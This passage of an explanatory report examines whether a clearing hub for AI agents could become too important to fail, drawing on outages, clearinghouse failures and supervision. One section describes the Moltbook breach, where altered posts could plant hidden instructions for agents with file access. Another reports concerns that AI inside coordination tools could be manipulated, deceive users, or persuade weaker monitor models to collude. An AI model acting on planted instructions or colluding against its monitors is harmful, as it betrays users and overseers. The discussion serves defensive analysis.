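Many requests may still have got through, so this was milder than the CME halt. But it hit several products at once, and anyone whose agents ran on Claude would have had trouble at the same time. If the hub's judge ran on Claude too, the same outage would disrupt both the agents' work and the hub's rulings on it. The judge's downtime also adds to the hub's own. If the hub's servers are down 0.05% of the time and its AI judge is unavailable 0.2% of the time, the hub can't issue rulings for nearly 22 hours a year. It could keep a second company's model in reserve, but the substitute might decide the same case differently, and an operator that had just lost a dispute would have reason to complain.

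### Still running, but wrong

A failure is more obvious when the hub stops than when it keeps running with corrupted data. In June 2024, a fault during a software update led the New York Stock Exchange to mistakenly halt trading in about 40 stocks and display trades at a 99% drop in price, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Frustration, Confusion Ripple Across Markets on CME Outage* (2025). A person who sees a large company lose 99% of its value in a moment will suspect an error, but an agent instructed to sell when the price falls might sell anyway.

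Cloudflare made a simpler mistake in February 2026. A cleanup job was supposed to remove unused blocks of internet addresses, but it read an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service, before engineers reversed the change. The disruption lasted six hours. Customers may not have realised that Cloudflare was the source, which made the fault harder to diagnose.

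Cloudflare promised, among other repairs, to watch for unusually widespread changes. A clearing hub could do the same. Suppose it rules on 1,000 jobs a day and normally finds 50 of them defective. If the failures are unrelated, chance alone will rarely push the count above 70, so the hub should stop payments and bring in a person if it finds 200 in a day. The alarm wouldn't show whether the hub's rule was broken or the agents' work had got worse, for example after a bad model update. It would also miss an error that affected only a few jobs a day.

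### Every agent's credentials in one place

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another, shows how a security flaw in a shared service can expose the agents that use it. At the end of January 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included credentials for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and private messages from 4,060 conversations. An outsider could have used the credentials to post and send messages as any agent on the site. Some of the messages contained passwords for unrelated services, so the flaw also exposed accounts elsewhere.

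The ability to change posts was probably more dangerous than the leak. Agents may act on what they read on Moltbook, and many of them ran on OpenClaw, software that can reach its user's files and passwords. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, warned that potentially millions of agents could pick up instructions hidden in an altered post. That figure is too high, because the site had 1.5 million registered agents, and Wiz traced them to only about 17,000 human owners, many of whom were running fleets of simple bots. Even a few thousand capable agents with access to people's files would still be a serious risk.

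Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook had closed the last hole by 01:00, just over three hours later. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the credentials, but they could still edit posts for more than an hour afterwards. Wiz doesn't report any malicious use, but a second researcher had independently found the same fault, so others could have too. Wiz says the episode raises questions about everything on the site during that period.

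At a clearing hub, the same access would let an intruder accept contracts in a participant's name, approve bad work or redirect a payment. Repair would also take longer than the few hours Moltbook needed to close its database, because the hub would then have to work out which contracts signed during the breach were genuine.

### Why an attacker would choose the hub

In the earlier margin example, one operator had $50,000 of collateral and unpaid fees tied up in the hub. If 1,000 operators are in that position, the hub controls $50 million. An attacker with a 10% chance of breaking into one operator's account can expect to gain $5,000. Attacking the hub offers the same expected gain with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The hub therefore has to be 1,000 times harder to break into than one operator's account to be no more tempting a target.

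A central hub may be more secure than the operators it serves, because it can afford a security team and most small operators can't. Suppose 1,000 operators each hold $50,000 and, on their own, each have a 1% chance per year of losing it. If a well-defended hub has a 0.5% chance per year of losing everything, it halves the total expected loss, from $500,000 a year to $250,000. But if the hub does fail, every operator loses its money on the same day, for a total of $50 million.

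Someone might want to corrupt a hub for its information and authority as well as its money. Its records show who is buying what, at what price and how urgently. Its power to rule on disputes could be worth more to a large participant than the money in its accounts, particularly if that participant could use the power unnoticed.

Suppose suppliers normally win 70% of their disputes, and somebody inside the hub lowers this to 65% for the rivals of a favoured platform. A supplier with 20 disputes a year would win 13 instead of 14, which looks like ordinary bad luck. By the usual statistical standards, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 675 disputes. No small supplier has that many, but 34 such suppliers would if they pooled a year's results. A hub that forbids participants to share its rulings protects their privacy, but also prevents them from detecting the bias this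 way.

Exclusion could be even harder to spot. If the hub also matches clients with agents, it could leave one supplier out of the search results. The supplier would receive no orders, just as it would if nobody wanted its services. An outside auditor could test for this by sending identical requests under different names and comparing the answers.

Someone other than the hub's owner could be giving the orders. People discussing AI coordination tools online in 2026 worried that an outsider could manipulate the AI systems inside them, or that those systems could have aims of their own. Such systems might negotiate for users, settle their disputes and hold confidential details of what they want. One participant considered manipulation the more pressing risk, because many of these tools could run on models not much stronger than today's, while a model would have to be considerably more capable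 to deceive its users effectively. The same person suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the main one and investigating any disagreement. Another participant was less reassured, because a capable model with bad aims might easily persuade simpler models to cooperate, and more coordination tools would give it more places to do so.

The order of priority seems right for a hub built now, since Moltbook shows that manipulation may require very little skill. Cross-checking with older models is also a good idea, but laborious. If an honest older model disagrees with the main one on 5% of cases, a hub with 10,000 rulings a day would have 500 disagreements to look into, and perhaps a handful would involve manipulation. An attacker could also write evidence that fools both models, particularly if they come from the same company.

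### More copies of the same software

The usual protection against an outage is a replica, a second copy of the system that takes over when the first fails. If each copy is down 0.05% of the time for unrelated reasons, and the switch between them always works, both are down at once only 0.000025% of the time. The last column of the table assumes instead that a tenth of the downtime comes from faults that all copies share.

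| Copies | Downtime per year if faults are unrelated | Downtime per year if a tenth is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Two | 8 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Three | less than 0.01 seconds | 26 minutes |

Even with this small overlap, the third copy adds almost nothing. The most obvious source of overlap is shared software, because a bug in it will be in every copy.

Microsoft had a failure of this kind on 12 November 2026, when Outlook, Teams and other services were down for about a day in 74 countries and territories. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, writes that the company traced the outage to a bug it had introduced in July on its network gateway servers. The problem spread worldwide when safeguards meant to contain regional problems failed. Greenbaum (2026), in *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage*, describes a dormant bug,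 an overload of traffic and failures that spread from one group of servers to the next. Microsoft had many servers in different places, but they carried the same bug, and the traffic from groups that failed seems to have added to the load on the rest. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected.

The backup can even cause the failure. A day later, the business software company Workday had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies, after an unintended connection between its disaster recovery system and its live databases. In October, a cable fault cut the main power to one of Google's London data centres, and misconfigured power-control equipment contributed to about six hours of disruption for customers.

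Replicas also don't protect against wrong answers. If the hub records a false breach against an agent, every copy will store it. Two programs written by separate teams would protect better, because the hub could hold a payment whenever their results differed. That costs roughly twice as much to build, and avoiding a possible error this way means delaying the payment.

### Records that participants can check

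Participants can protect themselves against altered records by keeping their own. The hub could sign every ruling and balance, just as the parties in RAILS sign their contract, and give each participant a copy. If an intruder later changed the $1,300 payment for Acme's bug fix to $300, the agent's operator could produce the signed copy showing $1,300.

Signatures protect against a corrupted hub only if the hub doesn't hold the keys that create them. An agent can sign its messages with a secret key that stays on its operator's computer, while the hub holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. An intruder at the hub could then read or delete the agent's messages but couldn't forge new ones. Moltbook's database, by contrast, contained everything needed to act as the agents.

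Signatures only partly protect against a dishonest hub. They prove what the hub decided, but a biased ruling can still carry a valid signature. The hub might also show different participants different versions of its records, which they would discover only by comparing them. Proving misconduct also doesn't settle how to respond to it. Bajillion halts the whole system, which limits the dishonesty but causes an outage for everyone else.

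### Going back to people

When technical problems shut CME's electronic trading in some agricultural contracts in April 2014, traders returned to the trading floor, as Ahmed, Matthews and colleagues recall in their report on the 2025 halt. CME has since closed most of its trading pits, so that fallback is largely gone. People can take over from a failed hub only if someone keeps paying for the space, staff and regular practice they need.

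Reviewers would also be much slower than the hub. A hub that rules on 10,000 jobs a day receives about 1,800 during a 4.4-hour outage. Twenty reviewers who need ten minutes per job could handle about 530 of them. The hub would have to decide beforehand which jobs to send them, perhaps those where a late answer would hurt somebody, and let the rest wait.

Settling without the hub may be easier than judging without it. If the hub in the three-firm example fails on Friday morning, but each firm has a signed statement of its net position from Thursday night, A can pay $20 directly to B and $10 to C. The hub's rules would need to treat these payments as settling A's debt, because A owes its $30 to the hub. The firms would also need a way to talk to each other. After the Microsoft outage took down email and Teams, people in the financial industry wondered whether regulators would look harder at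 the big communications providers, according to *It's incredible that, in reality, there is no backup to this* (Malakian, 2026).

### Taking payments back

Cloudflare could undo its bad cleanup job because restoring an address block mostly puts things back as they were. Payments are harder to reverse, since the seller may already have spent the money. The 24-hour appeal period in RAILS helps if someone finds the error within a day. Suppose a hub settles $1 million a day and a faulty rule affects every payment for three days before anyone notices. With a one-day window, $2 million would already be final. A three-day window would keep all the payments reversible, but sellers would then always have $3 million that they couldn't safely spend, instead of $1 million.

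Small payments may not justify the wait. A seller would probably prefer to accept the occasional error on a ten-cent purchase, but a $20,000 transfer to an account the participant has never used deserves a delay even if everything looks normal.

The power to reverse payments can also be abused. Someone who controlled the hub could let a friend's agent collect the goods and then cancel the payment, and the cancellation would look like a routine correction. For large reversals, the hub could require a second signature from someone who doesn't work for it and whose key it doesn't hold. That person would have to be reachable at night and on holidays, because outages can happen then, as CME's did on Thanksgiving evening.

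## Whether a clearing layer becomes too important to fail

A clearing hub has become too important to fail when its closure would do so much damage that everyone expects a government to rescue it. Outages usually end within hours, but a hub that runs out of money may never reopen, and a government then has to choose between paying for a rescue and accepting the damage.

A hub comes closer to being too important to fail when most open commitments run through it and participants can't move to a substitute quickly enough. A law that requires firms to use the hub adds to the problem, because they can't go back to dealing directly with each other. The hub's own size matters less than one might expect. In 1987, Hong Kong's government helped rescue a guarantor with less than US$3 million in capital and reserves.

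### Paris and Kuala Lumpur

The Caisse de Liquidation, which cleared sugar futures in Paris, failed after a boom in sugar prices ended in November 1974. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021), one member, Nataf, held 56% of all open positions, up from 9% in January, on behalf of about 600 small investors. The clearinghouse had no default fund, so it had to cover any loss beyond a member's margin from its own equity.

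By 25 November Nataf had fallen short on margin, but the clearinghouse let it keep registering trades for another week. On 2 December, with sugar down 21%, the clearinghouse declared Nataf in default and got the French commerce minister to close the market. It then tried to settle every contract at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, which was well above the market price. At that average, Nataf would not have been in default and the clearinghouse would have lost nothing. Traders who had correctly bet on a fall would have lost gains instead. They offered to take over Nataf's contracts at the 2 December price, which would have cost the clearinghouse less than a third of its equity, but it refused. A court ruled the closure unlawful in June 1975, and the clearinghouse never reopened.

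*The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) explains this behaviour using internal documents from the clearinghouse and Nataf. Owners can't lose more than their equity, so they have a reason to gamble when the clearinghouse is close to failing. In Paris, they risked all their equity to save less than a third of it. Leaving aside future business, that made sense for them only if they thought they had better than a two in three chance of getting their price.

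The temptation to delay closing out a failed member grows as the hub's equity shrinks relative to the possible loss. Suppose a hub with $10 million of equity can close out the member now and lose $8 million, or wait, with an even chance of losing nothing or $40 million. Waiting cuts the owners' average loss from $8 million to $5 million, because they can lose only their equity, but raises the total average loss from $8 million to $20 million. A hub for agents that both judged work and guaranteed payment could take this gamble less visibly. If a large operator was about to fail, the hub could rule that its late or faulty work was good enough, and nobody would have a claim.

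Kuala Lumpur's commodities clearing house failed in March 1984 because of one palm oil trader, Loo Cheng Ghee, who had sold more than he could deliver. When the clearing house asked his broker to restrict his trading, he spread it across five other brokers, and all six defaulted within two days. Some board members had reportedly hesitated to act because they held palm oil positions themselves. The market reopened after a week, but a year later trading was down by more than 95%.

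Both failures badly damaged their markets. Sugar traders could still use other clearinghouses for sugar futures, but Kuala Lumpur had the world's only palm oil futures exchange. The authorities in Hong Kong feared that damage would spread to the rest of the financial system, but the Reserve Bank of Australia does not describe this happening after either the sugar or the palm oil failure.

### Hong Kong, October 1987

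Hong Kong's futures exchange, its clearing house and the company that guaranteed its trades were three separate organisations. The guarantor had HK$15 million in capital and about HK$7.5 million in reserves. On Monday 19 October 1987 the share index fell by 11%, more than the margin on index futures covered. According to the Davison Report of 1988, parts of which Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission later published, brokers owed HK$382 million in margin and had not paid HK$108 million of it by the close on Tuesday. The unpaid amount was almost five times the guarantor's capital and reserves combined. By then the stock and futures exchanges had closed for the rest of the week.

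The guarantor's failure would also have hurt the stock market because of arbitrageurs, traders who had bought shares and sold index futures to profit from the price difference. As long as the guarantor paid, gains on their futures would offset losses on their shares. Without those payments, they would probably have had to sell the shares, which brokers valued at HK$5–6 billion, more than the entire stock market had traded on the Monday. The brokers asked for HK$1 billion of public money as part of a HK$2 billion capital injection. The government refused. It also refused to cancel all the futures at Monday's closing price, because that would have wiped out the arbitrageurs' gains and led to the same sales.

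Over the weekend it agreed to lend instead.

| Lender | Loan agreed on 24–25 October | Standby loan agreed on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Government's Exchange Fund | HK$1 billion | HK$1 billion |
| Guarantor's seven shareholders | HK$0.5 billion | none |
| Brokers and exchange members | HK$0.5 billion | none |
| Three large banks | none | HK$1 billion |
| Amount used | HK$1.795 billion | none |

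The brokers had calculated that HK$2 billion would cover a fall of 1,000 points, but the index fell by 1,120 on the day the market reopened, so the standby loan became necessary. Forty-five brokers defaulted. The guarantor used about 80 times its own capital and reserves. The Provisional Legislative Council's *Current status of the "Life Boat Loan"* (1997) reports that it drew almost the full HK$2 billion, which would make the multiple slightly higher. As part of the rescue, the exchange got new managers, and the arbitrageurs promised to hold their shares until the end of the year unless they closed out matching futures.

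The government had to justify using the Exchange Fund, which exists to protect the Hong Kong dollar, to support a guarantor with almost no capital. According to *Bank Rescue Operations*, a confidential official paper, the financial secretary decided this was lawful because the guarantor's failure would probably have hurt the exchange rate.

By June 1995 the lenders had been repaid with interest, and some money was left over. The funds came from defaulters and from a levy on trades at both exchanges, so people who had only ever bought shares helped pay for losses on futures. Cox, in *Central counterparties in crisis*, calls this the only known successful resolution of a central counterparty. The market reopened and the public got its money back. But the rescue also protected the arbitrageurs, mainly large foreign institutions, from the consequences of relying on a guarantor with so little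 money, which would have given them less reason to check the next one.

### What Bernanke drew from the crash

The same crash caused the cash squeeze at CME described earlier. According to The OTC Space's *History of Central Counterparty Failures and Near-Failures*, CME's bank, Continental Illinois, averted a failure by advancing the clearinghouse $400 million minutes before trading opened.

In *Clearing and Settlement during the Crash* (1990), the economist Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, compared clearinghouses with banks and insurers. He concluded that the Fed had played a vital role in protecting the clearing system in 1987. VoxEU's *Black Monday thirty years after* says most observers credit the Fed for the bank lending that got the market through the crash. *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government*, by a former Fed board member, lists 1987 as one of three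 occasions when the Fed stepped in to counter a threat from outside commercial banking.

No American clearinghouse failed in 1987, but the system needed the central bank to step in, as everyone involved could see, so it wasn't strong enough on its own. Money and Banking's *Black Monday 30 Years After* (2017) attributed the system's survival partly to luck and warned that there was still no mechanism for handling an insolvent clearing institution.

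Bernanke recalled in a later speech (Federal Reserve, 2011) that before the Fed existed, associations of banks that ran clearinghouses sometimes inspected members rumoured to be in trouble and lent to them. Emergency credit for a member therefore doesn't have to come from the public. But those associations could lend because their other members were sound, and an agent hub couldn't rely on such lending if the same faulty model had drained all of its participants' funds.

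### Who pays when the fund is empty

In the earlier example of a $200 million loss, a hub used up its default fund and every cash call its rules allowed, and was still $30 million short. Suppose it also owes a total of $120 million that day to four of its ten surviving participants, whose contracts have gained value. The table shows how the hub or the authorities could deal with the shortfall.

| Tool | How it would work here | Who bears the loss |
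|---|---|---|
| Cut gains | The hub pays the four participants 75 cents per dollar | Those whose contracts gained |
| Call for more cash | Each of the ten survivors pays another $3 million | All survivors, whichever way they had bet |
| Tear up contracts | The hub cancels contracts that it can't otherwise close out | Those on the other side of the cancelled contracts |
| Resolution with a public loan | Authorities take over, lend $30 million and recover it through a levy | Owners, then future users, and the public if the levy falls short |

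Cutting gains works immediately because the hub pays out less than it owes. But a gain on a contract often offsets a loss elsewhere. The buyer of server time in the margin example gained $20,000 because server time became more expensive. With a 25% cut, the buyer would receive $15,000 and still have to pay the higher price for server time.

A cash call spreads the loss more widely, provided participants can pay. In this example, cash calls have already reached the limit set by the rules, so a further call would need a separate power, such as one the authorities can use in a resolution.

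The effect of a tear-up depends on the price the hub uses to cancel contracts. Canceling at the current price stops further losses, and the other side keeps its gains so far but loses its protection from then on. Canceling at an older price also takes back gains, as the Paris clearinghouse tried to do. Unless the rules fix the price beforehand, the hub can choose one that favors it.

In a resolution, public authorities take over the hub and keep its essential services running. They can wipe out the owners' shares, move the business to another company and use other resolution tools. Creditors shouldn't end up worse off than they would have in an ordinary insolvency, which limits how the authorities can divide the losses.

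These tools would all work differently for agents, whose operators mostly expect fees for work rather than gains from price changes. If a supplier has spent $1,300 on a $1,500 job, a 25% cut reduces its payment to $1,125, so it loses $175 even though it did everything right. Tearing up a half-finished job could waste everything the supplier has spent. Cash calls would work most like they do in finance, but small operators may not have the cash. A hub for agents would therefore do better to build up the money beforehand with a small charge on each job.

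In April 2024 the Financial Stability Board set a global standard for clearinghouses that matter to more than one country's financial system. Under the standard, authorities should have resources and tools reserved for resolution, in addition to any the clearinghouse has left. These can include resolution funds, insurance, bonds whose holders absorb losses, and further cash calls or cuts to gains. Each country can choose its own mix, so the standard doesn't settle who should pay.

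Progress since then has mostly been national. Later in 2024, Australia gave its central bank the power to take over a failing clearing facility. In the United States, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule in force since January 2025 specifies what a clearinghouse's plan for recovery and orderly wind-down must contain. Agreement on funding is harder to reach. In September 2026, the SEC postponed a decision on whether an agency that clears US government bonds could set up a new fund to protect against members' bankruptcies. Smaller brokers had objected that they would pay for the largest members, according to Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review*.

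### Does the prospect of rescue make failure more likely?

Critics of clearing mandates argue that a government that forces firms to use a hub can hardly let it collapse, so the mandate acts as an implicit public guarantee. Suppose a hub has a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion loss that its resources don't cover. Higher margins would halve that chance but cost participants $5 million a year. Participants who expect to bear the whole loss should support higher margins, which would reduce their expected losses by $10 million a year. But if they expect the government to absorb three-quarters of the loss, that benefit drops to $2.5 million, and they should oppose the change because it costs them more than it saves.

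Participants can usually pressure a carelessly run hub by threatening to leave. Mandating central clearing weakens that threat unless they can move to a rival hub, and rivals may compete by lowering the margin they require.

A rescue loan that participants have to repay weakens discipline less than a gift does, and Hong Kong eventually recovered everything. But participants got credit that weekend on terms no private lender would have offered, and they didn't repay it in proportion to the risks they had taken.

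Defenders of central clearing reply that the losses are smaller than people fear. In *Don't fear the clearer*, Lipton simulated payments among clearinghouses and their members, including how defaults make markets more volatile and cause further defaults. For a bank with $300 billion of equity, default losses came to about $60 million, or 0.02% of its equity, at a 99% confidence level over one year. Extra margin demands came to $900 million. Lipton concludes that big, diversified members can absorb the losses and that the systemic danger is often overstated. The Reserve Bank of Australia adds that modern default funds, membership rules and supervision have largely dealt with the causes of the three historical failures.

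This is a good reason to think that an ordinary default won't bring down a large clearinghouse. It is weaker evidence about rescues, because a 99% level covers all but the worst year in a hundred, and a hub's failure should be much rarer than that. Lipton also finds that smaller members can be wiped out when other members fail. The argument that members can absorb the losses applies poorly to agents, because most agent operators would be small and clearing might make up nearly all of their business instead of a minor part.

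Clearinghouses also keep money at some of their member banks and borrow from those banks in emergencies. If such a bank failed, the clearinghouse could lose a member, a place to keep its cash and a source of credit on the same day. A hub for agents would have the same problem if the company that ran its AI judge was also one of its largest participants.

### The US Treasury mandate

The American government is now requiring much of the trading in its debt to move into clearinghouses. Yadav and Younger, in *Central Clearing the U.S. Treasury Market*, put that market at roughly $27 trillion. Treasury bonds also serve as collateral in the repo market, where financial firms borrow cash for short periods. Yadav and Younger expect clearing to make the failure of a trading partner less likely and less costly, but also to increase reliance on a few institutions vital to the financial system. They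 take no position on whether the mandate is wise.

In December 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring each direct member of a Treasury clearinghouse to clear all its eligible trades (Federal Register, 2024). The SEC estimated at the time that at least 80% of the cash market, where firms buy and sell the bonds outright, and 70–80% of the funding (repo) market weren't centrally cleared. After an extension, the deadlines are 31 December 2026 for cash trades and 30 June 2027 for repo.

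The SEC has also allowed some exceptions. On 30 October 2026 it exempted certain repo trades with foreign parties and between affiliated companies, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026). Gayed's *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit* (2026) reports that the foreign exemption is capped at 25% from June 2027 and 10% after June 2030. The SEC's staff have also said that firms can still trade directly with each other in certain cases when a clearinghouse is unavailable, as Markets Media's *SEC Updates on Work Toward Treasury Clearing* (2026) reports. This narrow exception matters because an outage at the clearinghouse could otherwise prevent firms with a legal duty to clear from trading.

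The mandate doesn't require everyone to use the same clearinghouse. The SEC lists three that are registered for Treasuries, which belong to the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC), CME and the exchange company ICE. CME's clearinghouse received approval on 1 December 2025 and began operating on 7 December 2026, 24 days before the first deadline, according to EconoTimes' *CME Group Launches Treasury Clearing Agency Ahead of U.S. Mandate* (2026). Pielichata reported in *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval* (2025) that some members weren't ready to commit to joining in 2026, and that FICC was improving its own services.

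CME's new clearinghouse opened a year after it was approved, even though CME already ran a major clearinghouse and a legal deadline gave it a ready supply of customers. Nobody could build such a substitute during a crisis. The new clearinghouse will make it easier to let FICC fail only if enough firms have already joined and tested it, and if it can take on many more trades at short notice.

### Could agents do without their hub?

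An agent hub can handle a large share of traffic without being too important to fail. The biggest x402 facilitator handles most of the payments on Base, but its failure would only be a nuisance, because it owes sellers nothing and others can submit the same kind of payment. The failure of a hub that held everyone's collateral and unpaid fees would be dangerous even if that hub had a much smaller share.

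The damage from a hub's failure depends on how much of its work others can take over, and how quickly. Suppose a hub clears 6,000 of the 10,000 jobs that agents finish each day. If it fails, rivals can immediately take on 1,000 of those jobs a day and people can handle another 500 by hand, which leaves 4,500 waiting each day. The backlog reaches 13,500 jobs if everyone can switch in three days, and 135,000 if switching takes 30 days. Shortening the switch from 30 days to three would reduce the backlog more than halving the hub's share would.

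How long the switch takes may depend on whether the new hub can read the agents' records. In RAILS, an agent with a good history posts less collateral. A hub that can't read that history may treat the agents as newcomers and require the full price of every job as collateral. The earlier operator, with 40 open jobs and $20,000 of collateral, would then need $60,000, possibly while its original $20,000 is still stuck in the failed hub. Signed records that any hub can check would avoid most of this problem, as long as other hubs accept the failed hub's old rulings.

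A hub for agents would be easier to close than a derivatives clearinghouse because its jobs are shorter. Interest rate swaps can run for decades, so somebody has to take over a failed clearinghouse's contracts. If most agent jobs last a day and appeals last another, a hub could stop accepting new work on Monday and finish nearly everything by Wednesday. It would need enough money to keep its servers and staff going until then, and it would have to keep collateral separate from its own funds so that creditors couldn't seize it. Week-long projects would take longer, but a few months of running costs should be enough for almost any job. An orderly closure would therefore be a realistic alternative to a rescue, which it often isn't in finance.

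If the hub failed, firms would still need a way to handle new work. Some could return to manual work for a while, but this gets harder as agents take over. A company that used to employ ten people to place orders and now employs two can't handle a week's orders by hand, and those two may no longer know the suppliers. A firm could test itself by running without the hub for one afternoon every few months and counting the orders that get through. If hospitals or food distributors did badly in such a test, the government would be under great pressure to rescue a failing hub, even if it had said it wouldn't.

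No law today requires agents to clear through a hub. But a large marketplace could require its suppliers to use a particular hub, and those that depended on the marketplace would have as little choice as if the law required it. They would at least need permission to deal directly when the hub was down.

### Several linked hubs

With several hubs, fewer users lose service when one fails, and a government could more credibly let it close. But splitting the market reduces netting, and a buyer at one hub cannot deal with a seller at another unless one of them joins both. Links between hubs can solve the second problem. Some European clearinghouses for shares already have them, so a buyer and a seller can each use their own clearinghouse for the same trade.

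A financial link means the hubs owe each other money. Suppose firm A clears at one hub and owes $100 to firm B, which clears at another. A's hub then owes $100 to B's hub. If A's hub collapses after posting only $60 of margin, B's hub has to cover the remaining $40, perhaps with money from members that have never dealt with A or its hub.

Shared members can spread trouble between clearinghouses even without financial links between them. The largest clearinghouses have many members in common, as *CCPs urged to coordinate on default management* points out, so several could be handling the same default at once. They would auction similar contracts to the same surviving banks, which might also face several cash calls.

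The table compares one hub with four equal ones. Each hub has a 0.5% chance per year of failing on its own. In the linked cases, a failure has a 20% chance of bringing down the others, either one by one or all together because they share a major member. The figures exclude any further spread.

| Arrangement | Chance per year that a given user loses its hub | Chance per year that everyone does |
|---|---|---|
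| One hub | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Four separate hubs | 0.5% | practically none |
| Four linked hubs, trouble reaches each one independently | 0.8% | 0.016% |
| Four linked hubs, trouble reaches all or none | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Links between hubs make each user somewhat more likely to lose its hub. If the hubs also share a major member that can bring them all down, the chance of a total failure is almost as high as with a single hub. The government would then have to rescue four hubs instead of one.

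Users may still prefer linked hubs if the links let them switch faster. If switching takes 30 days between separate hubs and three days between linked ones, linking cuts the average time lost from 0.15 days a year to 0.024, provided another hub is still running. In this example, links are worthwhile for the average user if they cut switching time by more than about 38%.

Hubs can provide much of that benefit without owing each other money. If they use the same formats for contracts and records, a client can switch hubs without starting again, and a loss at one hub doesn't spread to the others. If hubs also accept each other's rulings, one hub's mistakes can affect the rest, since an agent with a falsely clean record would get easy terms everywhere. A hub could limit this by giving less weight to records from other hubs until the agent has completed a few jobs at the new hub.

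Shared margin ties clearinghouses together more closely. CME and FICC let firms offset positions at one clearinghouse against positions at the other, which lowers the collateral they need. But Pielichata (2026) reported in *Clearers face heavy lift on CME-FICC cross-margin service* that uncertainty over how to close out a failed firm's positions was making it harder to extend the service to clients. If two agent hubs relied on the same $20,000 of collateral, they would have to agree beforehand which could use it first.

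## Who supervises the coordinator, and how

A government that doesn't want to rescue a hub has to keep it from failing. Clearinghouses have supervisors for this, who can inspect them, object to changes in their rules and, in the worst case, withdraw their licences. A hub for AI agents would have a supervisor like this only if it happened to fall under a law written for something else.

### How supervisors watch a clearinghouse

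The common standard is the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which central banks and securities regulators published in April 2012 through the committees now known as CPMI and IOSCO. Its 24 principles also cover large payment systems and securities depositories, and they bind only once a country writes them into its own rules. A clearinghouse's initial margin should cover at least 99% of the estimated future losses on a position, and its total resources should meet the cover one or cover two rule. It should also own enough liquid assets to pay six months of running costs and be able to restart critical computer systems within two hours.

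A clearinghouse needs a licence before it opens. Its supervisor then monitors changes to how it operates, because a new margin model can lower the collateral required from every member overnight. US law requires the most important clearinghouses to give 60 days' notice of changes that could materially affect their risks, and the regulator can object. In the European Union, supervisors must approve significant changes to risk models. Clearinghouses also publish their rules and regularly release figures on margin and default funds.

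Most of this would suit a hub that guarantees payments between agents. But none of the 24 principles sets a standard for whether a software module works, so a supervisor would have to write one. The standard could limit the share of rulings that human experts overturn in a random sample. If experts re-examine 200 rulings a month, they will find about four errors at a hub that gets 2% wrong and about ten at one that gets 5% wrong. An alarm set at eight errors would flag the worse hub in roughly four months out of five and wrongly flag the better one in about one month out of twenty.

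### The Bank of England's 2025 stress test

Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate a clearinghouse's losses if markets moved sharply and members failed at the same time. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) covered ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear. In its scenario, trade conflict and worries about government debt cause a global slowdown. The FTSE 100 share index falls by 16% in two days, Brent crude oil by 17% and copper by 10%, while the yield on ten-year British government bonds rises by 0.79 percentage points in five days. The two members whose failure would cost the others most then default together.

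The Bank rates this as a 1 in 3,500 event. Such a shock would happen about once every 14 years if the 3,500 are trading days, or about once every 70 years if they are separate five-day periods.

The table shows how much of the surviving members' default fund each service would use. The last column adds the cost of selling large positions slowly, assuming the clearinghouse can sell only a quarter of the normal trading volume each day.

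| Service | Default fund used | With the cost of selling large positions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE Clear Europe, futures and options | 19% | 39% |
| LME Clear, base metals | 12% | 53% |
| LCH, foreign exchange | none | 16% |
| LCH, repo | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| LCH, shares | none | none |

All the services could pay from money they already held. The Bank also tested about 1,000 other severe scenarios with a simpler model, and fewer than ten of them exhausted the money held in advance at any clearinghouse. The main test was harsh in one respect, because it assumed that no client of a failed member could move to another member. If all of them could, ICE's own capital would cover its loss without drawing on the members' fund.

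The results depend heavily on which way prices move. In the 2024 test, nine of LME Clear's 18 non-bank members lost more than their own resources covered, but none did in the 2025 test, where metal and commodity prices moved in the opposite direction. The Bank also reran the 2025 scenario with the price moves reversed, which raised ICE's use of its fund from 19% to 30%. But even the harshest version only doubled the original price changes, so copper fell by 20%, whereas nickel rose by more than 65% in a day in March 2022.

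The nickel crisis also involved a shortage of cash, which this test examined less closely. The Bank sent the clearinghouses a questionnaire about their access to cash instead of repeating the full liquidity test it ran in 2023. It estimated that the scenario would produce about £90 billion in variation margin calls and £8.4 billion in initial margin calls, and judged that the big banks facing the largest demands could probably pay. The Bank relied on the clearinghouses' own models to revalue their contracts, although it checked the data against other sources. It didn't use the exercise to check whether the clearinghouses were following the rules, and it won't run another public test until 2027.

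European tests have found a similar weakness in how clearinghouses cover large positions. *Six CCPs fail to cover concentration risk in Esma stress test* reported that all 16 clearinghouses passed overall, but that six charged far too little for the cost of selling such positions. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), launched its next test in April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA announces sixth stress test exercise for CCPs* (2026), the new test will also examine how clearinghouses would use their recovery tools and who would be affected.

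An agent hub has no long price history from which to draw stress-test scenarios. A supervisor could instead assume that every agent on the most popular model delivers bad work for two days, then check whether the hub could pay the claims and find enough reviewers. Testing only the failure of the two largest operators would miss this risk, because many operators may use the same model.

### Owners, participants and everyone else

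Supervision has to come from outside because the people inside a hub can all have good reasons to take too much risk. Suppose higher margin requirements would drive some business away but halve the yearly chance of a collapse, from 1% to 0.5%. A collapse would cost the owners $30 million, the participants $300 million and outsiders $900 million.

| Group | Yearly cost of higher margin | Expected losses avoided per year | Better off? |
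|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $2m in lost fees | $0.15m | No |
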